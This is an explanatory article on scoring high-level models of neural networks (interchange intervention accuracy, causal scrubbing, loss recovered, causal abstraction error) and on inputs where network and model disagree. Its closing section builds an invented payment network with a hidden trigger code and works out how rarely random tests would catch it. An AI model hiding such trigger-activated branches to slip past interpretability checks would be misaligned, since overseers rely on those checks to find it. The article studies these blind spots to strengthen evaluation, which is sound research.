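# Fidelity scores for high-level models of neural networks, and the inputs on which the two disagree

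## How a high-level model is tested against a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains trained neural networks by their internal workings. A network computes with thousands to billions of numbers, and reading them directly explains very little. Researchers therefore often propose a simple algorithm for the network's task, with a few steps that a person can follow, and then test whether the network works in the same way. The algorithm is called a *high-level model* of the network, and the theory behind the test is called *causal abstraction*. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have also applied the theory to weather patterns and human brains, where they also need to relate a very detailed description to a coarse one.

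Testing a high-level model against a network requires changing something inside the network, because comparing outputs cannot show which intermediate steps the network uses. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two formulas, "(A and B) or C" and "(A or C) and (B or C)", that have the same truth value for every combination of A, B and C. Input-output testing therefore cannot distinguish a network that computes the first from one that computes the second, even though only the first formula has "A and B" as an intermediate step.

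### Causal models and alignments

A *causal model* has variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from those of other variables. Input variables take their values from outside the model, output variables don't affect any other variables, and the rest are intermediate. To *intervene* on a variable is to replace its mechanism with a fixed value and recompute every variable that depends on it.

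*Causal Abstraction* uses a task called hierarchical equality as its worked example. The input is two pairs of shapes. The right output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, Y1 for whether the first pair matches and Y2 for whether the second does, and outputs True when Y1 equals Y2.

A neural network fits the same definition. Each neuron is a variable whose values are real numbers, and its mechanism is a weighted sum of the neurons feeding into it, usually passed through a simple non-linear function. The algorithm has seven variables, and the network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for the task has thirty-four: eight input neurons, twenty-four hidden neurons in three layers, and two output neurons.

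An *alignment* connects the high-level model to the network. It assigns each high-level variable a group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a way to translate the group's values into values of the high-level variable. In the hand-built network, two input neurons represent each shape. In the first hidden layer, four neurons represent Y1 and the other four represent Y2. The output is True when the value of one output neuron exceeds that of the other.

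That leaves sixteen neurons, the whole of the second and third hidden layers, in no group. These are the *unmapped variables*. Every useful alignment has some, since a high-level model that accounted for every neuron would not simplify the network. Unmapped neurons still compute, and what they compute can affect the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers claim carry out a task by themselves. Even where a circuit captures the main mechanism, components outside it may still handle edge cases.

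### Exact abstraction

Take an input x and an intervention i on the network. There are two ways to get from them to a high-level result. One can run the network with the intervention in place and then translate the state it ends in. Or one can translate the input and the intervention first, and run the high-level model on those. Writing N for the network, H for the high-level model and τ for the translation that the alignment supplies, the requirement is that both give the same result:

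τ( N with i, run on x ) = H with τ(i), run on τ(x)

The high-level model is an *exact abstraction* of the network, under that alignment, if the equation holds for every input and every permitted intervention.

An intervention on the network is permitted only if it corresponds to an intervention on the high-level model. Overwriting just one of the four neurons that jointly represent Y1 has no such counterpart. Testing also requires a way to identify which activations (the numbers that neurons take on) mean "Y1 is True". Usually, an input is run through the network, Y1 is computed for the same input in the high-level model, and the two results are paired. Activations that no input produces are therefore left unpaired, and no test can use them as the value of Y1. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats the resulting relation as a separate, weaker notion called "interchange abstraction",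 because it covers only internal values that arise from the network's own inputs.

Exact abstraction fails if the high-level model and the network disagree even once. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, consider a perfect fit unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks. In practice, researchers report a fidelity score, and graded definitions of abstraction give that score a meaning.

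### One interchange intervention

The standard test is the *interchange intervention*. It needs two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. On the equality task it goes like this:

1. Take (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) as the base. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the ordinary output is False. Take (square, triangle, triangle, triangle) as the source.
2. Run the high-level model on the source and note the value of Y1. A square is not a triangle, so Y1 is False.
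3. Run the high-level model on the base with Y1 fixed at False. Y2 is False as well, so the two are now equal and the output changes to True. This is the prediction.
4. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the four neurons that stand for Y1. Then run the network on the base, overwrite those four neurons with the recorded numbers, and let the later layers finish. If the output is True, the network and the high-level model agree on this test.

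The task has 81 possible inputs, so there are 6,561 ordered pairs of base and source. If Y1 and Y2 take their values from separate sources, there are 531,441 combinations. Geiger and colleagues could run all of them in code, and the hand-built network passed every one.

For networks that do not pass every test, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced *interchange intervention accuracy*, or IIA. Write N(b←s) for the network's translated output on base b after the swap from source s, and H(b←s) for the output of the high-level model after the matching swap. With n possible inputs, the IIA for one variable is

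IIA = (1/n²) × Σ 1[ N(b←s) = H(b←s) ]

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs (b, s), and 1[…] equals 1 if the two outputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Only outputs enter the comparison. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, stress this: the formula uses the output of the high-level model under the intervention, and nothing about its variables, its mechanisms or its causal graph.

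### A network with perfect behaviour and an IIA of 81.25 percent

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the score with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "and" on two truth values, with 1 for True and 0 for False. The high-level model copies the first input into a variable V1 and the second into V2, and outputs True if both are True. The network has two hidden neurons:

H1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2

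H2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.50·x2

It outputs True if H1 + H2 − 1 is above zero. The alignment pairs H1 with V1 and H2 with V2.

On the four ordinary inputs the network makes no mistakes. For (True, True) the total is 0.50 + 0.55 − 1 = 0.05, just above zero, and for the other three it is −0.45 or lower. There are sixteen ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, so 32 interchange interventions in all. Six of them fail:

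| Variable swapped | Base | Source | High-level output | Network total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | (False, True) | (True, False) | True | 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 |
| V1 | (True, True) | (True, False) | True | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 |
| V1 | (False, True) | (True, True) | True | 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 |
| V2 | (True, False) | (False, True) | True | 0.45 + 0.50 − 1 = −0.05 |
| V2 | (True, False) | (True, True) | True | 0.45 + 0.55 − 1 = 0 |
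| V2 | (True, True) | (False, True) | True | 0.50 + 0.50 − 1 = 0 |

The other 26 succeed, and 26/32 is 81.25 percent. (Four of the six failures land exactly on the threshold. If a total of zero counted as True, the score would be 93.75 percent.)

The cause is a small leak. Each hidden neuron should depend on only one input, but it also picks up 0.05 from the other. Without the leaks, the total for (True, True) would be 0.95 − 1, which is below zero, so the network gets that input right only because both leaks are present. A swap can remove one or both of them. In the second row of the table, the first input is True in both the base and the source, so the high-level model predicts that the swap will change nothing, but the network's output flips. Geiger and colleagues then trained the network on a single such intervention. One weight update raised the IIA to 100 percent without changing the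 network's behaviour on ordinary inputs.

The failures are also unevenly spread. The high-level output is False in 24 of the 32 tests, and the network agrees on all of them. It is True in the other eight, and the network agrees on only two. The overall score of 81.25 percent is therefore an average of 100 percent on the first group and 25 percent on the second, a difference that can't be seen from the score alone. A device that always output False would score 75 percent on the same tests.

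### Searching for the alignment

In the examples so far, particular neurons stood for particular variables. This is rarely true of trained networks. Geiger and colleagues, in *Finding Alignments*, give the example of another two-neuron network for "and", whose hidden layer holds the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron mixes both. Swapping the first neuron from source (True, True) into base (False, True) gives a total of about −0.26, so the network outputs False where the high-level model outputs True. If the hidden layer is rotated back by 20 degrees before the swap and the rotation is undone afterwards, every test succeeds. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. It multiplies a layer's activations by an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), replaces a chosen number of the rotated coordinates with those of the source, rotates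 back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the matrix, but not the network or the high-level model, to bring the outputs after the swap closer to those of the high-level model. The chosen coordinates form a subspace, a set of directions across many neurons, which then stands for the variable. The remaining directions keep their values from the base, so they are the unmapped part of that layer.

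On a network trained for hierarchical equality, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 0.60, both measured on the data used for the search. Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed at chance. It could not raise the IIA when the hidden layers were small, but it could when they were orders of magnitude wider than the input. A high score after a search therefore depends partly on how large a space was searched. Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps for a related reason, which is that a successful non-linear alignment is weaker evidence that the high-level model describes the network.

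### The evaluation distribution and the disagreement set

The formula for IIA gives every pair of inputs equal weight. A language model has too many possible pairs to run them all, so researchers run a sample and must choose what to sample from. *Causal Abstraction* defines IIA more generally as an expectation under a probability distribution over interventions, the *evaluation distribution* D. D determines which inputs can occur, how base inputs are paired with source inputs, and which variables the tests swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines abstraction itself relative to a dataset of input pairs, so even a perfect fit is established only for that dataset.

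The choice of D is usually reasonable, but it also usually affects the result. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) studied how Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, decides whether a price lies between two bounds. They kept the gap between the bounds from 2.50 to 7.50 dollars because Alpaca made errors outside that range and they wanted to study a task it could do. Two high-level models that check the price against one or both bounds reached an IIA at or above Alpaca's task accuracy of 85 percent. Two other high-level models, one of them based on the midpoint between the bounds, peaked at around 72 percent. These results are good evidence for boundary checks when the gap is within the tested range, but they provide no evidence about narrower gaps.

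Li and colleagues instead test only inputs that the network gets right, for the sound reason that ordinary mistakes at the task would otherwise count against a correct explanation. But if an unmapped part of the network changes the output under a rare condition, the result looks like a wrong answer to the researcher, and this filter removes the input before the explanation is tested.

The *disagreement set* contains the pairs on which the two models part ways, that is, all (b, s) for which N(b←s) ≠ H(b←s). Its probability under D is the *disagreement rate*, and the score is what remains:

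IIA = 1 − P_D(disagreement set)

Some members of the set are ordinary inputs. When base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing, so a disagreement means that the high-level model mispredicts the network's behavior without intervention. Other members exist only under intervention. All six failures of the "and" network are of this kind, because they occur in combinations of H1 and H2 that no input produces, so they never arise in ordinary use. IIA treats both kinds alike and weights each disagreement by how often D produces it.

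Geiger and colleagues, in *Inducing Causal Structure*, argue that a higher IIA better justifies reasoning about the high-level model in place of the network. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) goes further, taking a high IIA to mean that the network faithfully implements the hypothesis. Anyone who reads the score this way will rely on the high-level model for inputs that nobody has tried, including the few where a wrong prediction would matter most. But as Li and colleagues point out, IIA does not show how the failures are distributed over the inputs. A network can score 99 percent whether its disagreements with the high-level model are scattered and trivial or occur every time one particular kind of input appears. Even a score of 100 percent on a sample leaves open what the network does on inputs that D excludes or that are too rare to have appeared in the sample.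 It is therefore unclear how much a high score constrains what the network does on the inputs that matter most, if those inputs make up little or none of the evaluation distribution.

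## The scores used when the fit is partial

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, so it cannot rank two high-level models that each get some tests wrong. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define a graded version, which they call an approximate transformation. It leaves three choices to the researcher:

- a similarity function Sim, which takes a result from the network and a result from the high-level model and returns a number for how alike they are
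- a probability distribution P over interventions (setting the input counts as an intervention, so P also covers which inputs occur)
- a statistic S, such as the mean, which turns all those numbers into one

With N, H and τ as before, the score is

score = S over i ~ P of Sim( τ(N with i), H with τ(i) )

IIA is the special case in which Sim is 1 for matching outputs and 0 otherwise, P is the evaluation distribution, and S is the mean. Changing any of the three changes the score, and sometimes the conclusion about the network.

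### Mean and maximum

The choice between worst-case and average scores is older than IIA. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) relaxed exact abstraction for scientific models in general, such as the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still extremely useful for predicting and controlling them. They measure the distance between the detailed and abstract models' results under each intervention. Their first definition takes the largest distance over all interventions, and a later one takes the average under a probability distribution over interventions. A small worst-case distance lets someone use the abstract model without knowing which interventions will come up, but an average is only informative if the distribution resembles actual use.

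Even the worst case depends on which interventions are allowed. Beckers and colleagues give every causal model a set of allowed interventions, which can leave out those that don't interest the modeller or that nobody could carry out. The worst case is the maximum over that set only.

An invented example shows how much the verdicts can differ. Two networks add two digits from 0 to 9. Both have the same high-level model, which stores the first digit in V1 and the second in V2 and outputs V1 + V2. Both networks keep the digits in separate groups of neurons and make errors only in the last step. The "reset" network outputs 0 instead of 18 when both digits are 9. The "off-by-one" network outputs a sum that is 1 too low whenever exactly one of the digits is 9, which happens in 18 of the 100 combinations. Each test sets V1 and V2 to one of the 100 combinations, all equally likely.

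| Score | Reset network | Off-by-one network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests with matching outputs | 99% | 82% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Largest absolute error | 18 | 1 |

The high-level model describes the reset network far better than the off-by-one network when scored by matching outputs, equally well when scored by mean error, and far worse when scored by largest error. If the tests used only the digits 0 to 8, both networks would get a perfect score on every row.

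The maximum is of little use with IIA's similarity function, which only checks whether outputs match. A single mismatch anywhere gives the worst possible value, so both networks above would fail. The maximum is useful only with a distance that distinguishes small errors from large ones.

Later work is split in the same way. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) identifies one earlier measure that takes the worst case over interventions and two that take the expectation. The paper uses the expectation because it is easier to estimate by sampling. This is a strong practical reason, since a sample can easily miss the worst case, but it does not bear on which errors matter.

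### Causal scrubbing

IIA checks whether the output changes in the way the high-level model predicts. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead makes only replacements that should change nothing, as many at once as it can, and measures how well the network still performs. A hypothesis in this method consists of a high-level model and a list of which parts of the network correspond to which variables. The list does not need to specify which activations stand for which values.

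In the example that Redwood Research use to explain the method, a network receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A computes whether the first number is above 3, component B computes whether the second is, and component D computes whether at least one of them is. Component C and the third number play no role. One run of the algorithm might go like this:

1. Draw a reference input at random, say (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is True. Only this right answer will be used at the end.
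2. For D, draw an input that agrees with the reference on "at least one of the first two is above 3". The input (8, 0, 4) will do.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the first number is above 3, say (6, 2, 9). For B, draw one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on whether the second number is above 3, say (1, 3, 5). For C, draw any input.
4. Run A with 6 as its first number and with the other two numbers from a random input. Run B with 3 as its second number and, again, the rest from a random input. Run C on the input drawn for it.
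5. Feed the three results into D, and compare the final output with True.

Comparing the output with the right answer gives a *loss*, which is higher the worse the output fits. The average loss over many repetitions is the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed network has kept everything that matters, so its average loss should equal that of the intact network. In one of Redwood Research's experiments, the combined hypothesis mixed up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

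The replacements always come from real inputs, a choice Redwood Research defends. Many researchers test whether a component is irrelevant by setting its activation to zero or to its average. But they usually want to test whether the component carries information relevant to the task, and deleting it doesn't test that. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a hypothetical network with three modules, trained with modules randomly switched off. The network normally uses the first two modules and falls back on the third when the second is off. Setting the second module to zero does almost no harm, so the module looks useless. Replacing its activation with one from another input does a lot of harm, because the network then relies on information about the wrong input.

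Causal scrubbing also treats unmapped parts of the network differently from IIA. An interchange intervention leaves them at their values on the base input, whereas scrubbing replaces those values with ones from random inputs, so performance drops if an unmapped part regularly contributes to the right answer.

### Loss recovered

A scrubbed loss of, say, 0.5 means little without something to compare it with. Redwood Research therefore place it on a scale between two other losses:

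loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_intact)

L_intact is the average loss of the unaltered network. L_random is the loss after shuffling the right answers among the inputs, so that the network's outputs are unrelated to the answers. A score of 100 percent means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0 percent means that it raised the loss to L_random. Scores can also be above 100 percent or below 0. *Causal scrubbing* warns in its appendix that the percentage is not very meaningful as a fraction and is mainly useful for comparing hypotheses.

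Redwood Research used the score this way in a study of induction heads, which are components of language models that continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A. The usual simple account recovered only 35 percent of the loss in a two-layer model. Redwood Research then revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens (the words or word fragments that the model reads) instead of one, add information from the current position, and treat three heads in the first layer as a special case. The revised account recovered 86 percent.

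The appendix gives noise as the main reason for averaging the loss instead of comparing the outputs of the scrubbed and intact networks directly. Part of what a network does is random error, and a test of the full distribution of outputs would require an explanation of that too. Even a network with random weights, which does nothing interesting, would need explaining. Proponents would also count as noise a heuristic that affects some of the inputs but leaves average performance unchanged. That is reasonable for explaining why a network does well on a dataset, but a researcher studying what the network does in rare cases may need to find exactly such a heuristic.

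One reader of the appendix objected that a hypothesis could recover all the loss while getting nearly every output wrong. For example, if a network computes sin(x) and is scored on data where the right answer is always 0, a part of the network that computes cos(x) would have the same mean squared error. Redwood Research replied that researchers can choose the measure of performance, and should pick one that fits the behaviour to be explained. They added that comparing outputs directly would rule out more false hypotheses, but not all of them. If a network computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x), a hypothesis that includes only the first term matches the output but misses two thirds of the mechanism.

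### What scrubbing cannot test

Redwood Research concede several limits of scrubbing. One that matters for rare conditions is that scrubbing can only use replacements that exist in the dataset. Their example is a hypothesis about texts with a certain first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a certain last name at positions 13, 46 and 234. A large collection of web pages probably contains only one such text, so there is nothing to swap it with. Researchers can avoid this problem if they can generate matching inputs another way, but they must already know which property to generate.

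Scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always or almost always occur together in the dataset. Suppose a component detects A, but the hypothesis is that it detects B. Permitted replacements preserve both, so the score stays high. Inputs with only one of the two features are missing from the data or too few to affect the average.

Redwood Research also point out an inconsistency in how their own algorithm is used. The algorithm allows replacements only from inputs on which a variable has exactly the same value, but researchers then accept hypotheses that recover well under 100 percent.

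A false hypothesis can even improve the scrubbed network's performance. Some networks contain a heuristic and a second component that suppresses it where it does not apply. On a dataset where the heuristic always applies, the second component only lowers performance, so scrubbing under a hypothesis that ignores it produces a misleading gain. That gain can hide the loss from another omission in the hypothesis. The ignored component still determines what the network does on inputs where the heuristic does not apply.

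The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* constructs a starker case. The task is to guess the last bit of the hash of a number, which the network cannot compute, so its guesses are right half the time. Half the inputs carry the mark EASY and half the mark HARD:

| Mode | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The best policy is to guess on EASY inputs, for an average of 0.5 points, and to answer "I don't know" on HARD ones. This averages 0.25 points overall. A false hypothesis would be that the network guesses on EASY inputs and answers correctly on HARD ones. Under this hypothesis, when the reference input is HARD, scrubbing replaces it half the time with another HARD input, for which the network answers "I don't know" and scores 0. The other half of the time, scrubbing replaces it with an EASY input on which the network guesses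 the bit that was correct for the reference, and this scores 10. The HARD average rises to 5, and the EASY average falls to 0.25 because half the guesses become "I don't know". Overall, the scrubbed network averages 2.625 points, more than ten times the real network's score.

A true hypothesis should leave the score unchanged, so a careful researcher would notice a gain that large. But someone who checks only for a drop in performance would accept the hypothesis, even though it is wrong about every high-stakes input.

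### Cancellation

Gains are harder to notice when losses elsewhere offset them. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* calls this failure *cancellation*, and tests causal scrubbing on small artificial programs whose workings are known.

The method did well in the first of these tests. The program added four digits in a fixed order, and the researchers scored all 24 hypotheses about the order. The correct hypothesis and the one that swapped only the first two digits both had a scrubbed loss of 0, as they should. The loss grew as more of the order was wrong.

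Cancellation appeared when the program itself made mistakes. In the simplest case the input is two bits and the right answer is their XOR, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The program just returns the first bit. The false hypothesis is that it returns the second bit. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit and draws the first at random:

| Input | Right answer | Program's output | Loss | Average loss after scrubbing |
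|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The loss changes on every input, but the average stays at 0.5. This program does no better than random guessing, so one might object that there was no performance to explain. The second example avoids this objection. The input is a list of digits followed by a last element that is either −1 or +1, and the right answer is the sum of the whole list. The program computes the sum and mistakenly adds 2. The false hypothesis is that the last element does not affect the program's output.

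Scrubbing draws the last element at random. Half the time it stays the same, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time +1 becomes −1, and the error falls to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. In the remaining quarter −1 becomes +1, and the error rises to 4. The average is 2, as before. With random answers the loss is 6, so the score is (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100 percent.

Loss recovered averages the losses before comparing them, so increases and decreases can cancel. In the general recipe of Geiger and colleagues, a similarity function first compares the two models on each intervention, and a statistic then summarizes the results. Averaging the absolute change in loss on each draw would give 1 instead of 0 in the second example.

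Cancellation can hide only a limited amount of damage. Loss of this kind cannot fall below zero, so scrubbing cannot reduce it on average by more than the network's original average loss. Without the mistaken 2, the program in the second example would have had a loss of 0, scrubbing would have raised it to 1, and the false hypothesis would have been caught. *Practical Pitfalls* therefore advises caution with networks that do poorly on the task. Language models are a hard case because no model can predict every next word, so there is always some loss that scrubbing could reduce, offsetting increases elsewhere.

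The simplest response is to look at the loss on individual inputs. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends this and reports that researchers at Redwood had already started doing it. This would expose the problem in both examples, but it makes noise a problem again and only helps with inputs in the sample.

The other reply is to let an adversary add details to the hypothesis. In the version in the appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, the algorithm then makes only the replacements that both the original hypothesis and the added details permit. If the predicted loss changes a lot, the original hypothesis left something out. In the XOR example, the adversary could add that the first bit matters whenever the second is 1. Inputs 01 and 11 then keep their loss of 1, inputs 00 and 10 still average 0.5, and the overall loss rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

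The same adversary can't raise the average error of the sum with the mistaken 2. Whatever it adds, the algorithm still draws replacements at random from the inputs that count as equivalent, so −1 becomes +1 as often as +1 becomes −1, and the average error stays at 2. A stronger adversary picks the worst replacement that the hypothesis permits, which moves the score from the mean towards the maximum, this time over replacements. It would always put +1 in the last place, making the error 4 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, an average of 3.

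Neither adversary is a finished method. Before comparing a network with a high-level model, researchers often rewrite the network as an equivalent set of steps, and the adversary may call for a rewriting that is incompatible with the original one. The appendix calls this "a pretty bad problem" and reports that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of such explanations, had not solved it either. It also suggests that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation.

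### A score of 72 percent that is worse than a constant guess

The percentage also depends heavily on which result counts as 0%. Redwood Research applied scrubbing to a small network that reads up to 40 parentheses and classifies them as balanced or unbalanced. Their hypothesis had three parts. The first was that two attention heads check whether there are equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and whether the sequence starts with an opening one, while a third head checks the nesting depth. The other two parts specified how these heads get their information.

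About 26 percent of the test sequences were balanced, so a device that ignores its input and always reports a 26 percent chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.57. The last two columns for that device follow from the same formula and frequencies; the other values were measured.

| | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Parts 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
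| Constant guess | 0.57 | 87% | 74% |
| Parts 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All three parts | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The full hypothesis does worse than the constant guess, as the team later acknowledged. Their note gives its score as 80 percent in one place and 72 percent in another. The original results also give 72 percent, which matches the formula: (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003) is 71.6 percent. The scores look high because the shuffled baseline is so bad. The network is almost always very confident, so shuffling the answers makes it confidently wrong. If the constant guess were the zero point, parts 1 and 2 would recover about 8 percent, which is within sampling error of zero, and the full hypothesis would score about −113 percent.

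The team still considered the explanation meaningful, because this loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily and they expected that simply rescaling the scrubbed network's outputs would do much better than a constant guess. The accuracy figures partly support them, since the scrubbed network classifies 82 percent of sequences correctly and the constant guess only 74 percent. A critic replied that nobody outside the team should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant guess's without extensive justification. Both points seem fair. The hypothesis has captured something real about the network, but "72 percent" is a poor measure of how much.

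In an earlier step of the same work, the average hid a much higher loss on balanced sequences. In the first version of the hypothesis, two of the heads checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. This version scored 88 percent overall, but its scrubbed loss was 0.25 on unbalanced sequences and 1.31 on balanced ones, which were the minority. Adding the check that a sequence starts with an opening parenthesis halved the loss on balanced sequences to 0.65 and raised the overall score to 93 percent. The team remarked that nobody could have told from the 88 percent alone that the correction was needed.

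Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the scrubbing work, wrote in a later review that he still considered scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour an explanation covers. In his view, no one has produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy size, and the poor scores helped persuade Redwood Research to give up interpretability work. He would prefer researchers to judge their techniques by their performance on practical tasks. Another commenter replied that scrubbing had been used with decent success on many tiny models, and that an account of how one network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well. He agreed that the usually low scores were partly why few researchers had adopted the method.

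### A benchmark with known answers

Nobody knows the right high-level model of a trained network in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a low score means a bad explanation or a bad score. Méloux and colleagues avoid this problem by using ten simulated systems whose correct high-level models are known. These include a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network, and the MOS 6502, a processor from the 1970s. Only one is a neural network, and it was not trained. A compiler called Tracr produced its weights from a short program for ranking numbers. For each system, they also built incorrect versions by changing the high-level model, the alignment or the conditions under which it holds. A good score should separate the correct version from the incorrect ones.

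They compared more than thirty scores. Those that measure only outputs, statistical dependence, or whether internal states contain certain information did not reliably separate the two. Scores based on interventions did best overall, but they varied widely. In six small experiments, each with one subtle flaw, IIA detected the flaw in two.

Their own score is the *causal abstraction error*, or CAE. It follows the same general recipe: a distance between the two models under matching interventions, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic, in this case the mean. It differs from IIA in two ways that matter here. The first is the distribution, which does not take internal values from runs on other inputs. The top-down version of CAE picks how many high-level variables to set, then which ones, and then draws each variable's value uniformly from all its possible values. Values that rarely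 occur in ordinary use are therefore drawn as often as common ones.

The other difference is that the algorithm tests the unmapped variables. In some trials, after setting the mapped variables as usual, it overwrites the unmapped ones with Gaussian noise if they are continuous, small random steps if they are whole numbers, and random values if they are true or false. The high-level model has no counterpart for this change, so its prediction stays the same. If the low-level model's output changes, the unmapped variables affect it in a way that the high-level model leaves out.

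CAE detected all six flaws with this test but missed two without it. One of the two was a leak through an XOR, which CAE without the test missed no matter how many interventions the researchers ran.

In the experiment on internal states that no input can reach, the test's noise sometimes pushed the correct version into those states, which raised its error and narrowed the gap between the correct and incorrect versions. Redwood Research draw their replacements from real inputs to avoid this kind of problem. The test probably also works less well against unmapped parts that are idle most of the time than against parts that are always active, because random noise is unlikely to reproduce the particular pattern of activations that a rare condition creates.

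For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell correct from incorrect nearly every time. That number depends on how often the flaws appeared. Méloux and colleagues checked this with the ranking program, using a high-level model that goes wrong only when the first number in the list is also the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a list of length ℓ. They calculated that 95 percent reliability should take about 2.5 × ℓ interventions, and the measurements matched this closely for lists of 2 to 15 numbers. The size of the network made no difference. They conclude that the number of interventions needed to detect an error is proportional to its rarity, and they present this as good news because rare errors remain detectable. An error that appears once in fifteen tests takes 38 interventions to detect. If the same proportion held, an error that appears once in a million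 tests would take about 2.5 million, and the test distribution would have to include the condition that triggers it.

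## How a high score can leave room for a rare branch

### The payment network

The errors in the examples so far were common enough for a few hundred random tests to find them. The *payment network*, an invented example, has a much rarer one. A bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse payments. Researchers propose a high-level model with one intermediate variable, O, which is True if a payment is over the customer's limit. The high-level model refuses the payment if O is True and approves it if O is False. The network does the same, except that it also approves over-limit payments that carry one particular reference code.

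The code appears on 1 payment in 1,000,000. Half of all payments are over the limit, and the code is equally rare on either side of it. (A bank where half the payments are over the limit would be a strange one, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

| Payment | Share of all payments | High-level model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under the limit, no code | 49.99995% | approves | approves |
| Under the limit, with code | 0.00005% | approves | approves |
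| Over the limit, no code | 49.99995% | refuses | refuses |
| Over the limit, with code | 0.00005% | refuses | approves |

The exception is a *branch*, a part of the network's computation that changes the output only when the input meets some condition. On plain inputs, the two models disagree only if a payment has the code and is over the limit. The disagreement rate is therefore 1/1,000,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 2 million.

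Interchange interventions on O give the same rate, though from partly different payments. Assume that the neurons aligned with O carry only the comparison with the limit, and that unmapped neurons detect the code. A swap then gives O its value on the source and leaves the code detector at its value on the base. The high-level model refuses whenever the source is over the limit, but the network refuses only if the base also lacks the code. They disagree on every pair in which the base has the code and the source is over the limit:

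P(base has code) × P(source over limit) = 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 5 in 10 million

The base payment can be under the limit. The network would approve such a payment without the swap, but it still approves it after the swap sets O to True, which exposes the branch. If the code acted earlier in the network, by suppressing the over-limit signal, it would have to be on the source payment instead to expose the branch, and the rate would still be 5 in 10 million.

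Li and colleagues' filter keeps only inputs that the network gets right. If refusal is the right answer for every payment over the limit, the filter removes the inputs that trigger the branch, so comparisons on plain inputs can't show it. Swaps can still show it when the base is a payment under the limit that carries the code, but only half as often as without the filter.

Real networks also make trivial errors. Suppose this one represents amounts slightly inaccurately, so that it gives the wrong answer on 1 percent of payments, all within a few cents of the limit. Without the branch, the score would be exactly 99 percent. With the branch,

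disagreement rate = 0.999999 × 0.01 + 0.000001 × 0.5 = 0.01000049

and the score is 98.99995 percent. Any researcher would report 99 percent in both cases.

The errors near the limit go in both directions, involve a few cents and benefit nobody in particular, whereas the code turns a system that protects account holders into one that pays whoever knows the code. Such a branch is *goal-relevant*, meaning that it changes which outcome the network's outputs promote. The term describes the outputs' effects and does not assume that the network wants anything.

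### What random testing finds

A random test finds the branch only if its input falls in the disagreement set that the branch creates. If each test does so with probability p, n independent tests all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−pn) when p is small. For the payment network, the probability that 10,000 tests all miss the branch is about e^(−0.005), or 99.5 percent. For a 95 percent chance of at least one hit, pn has to be about 3, because e^(−3) is about 5 percent. That takes about 6 million tests.

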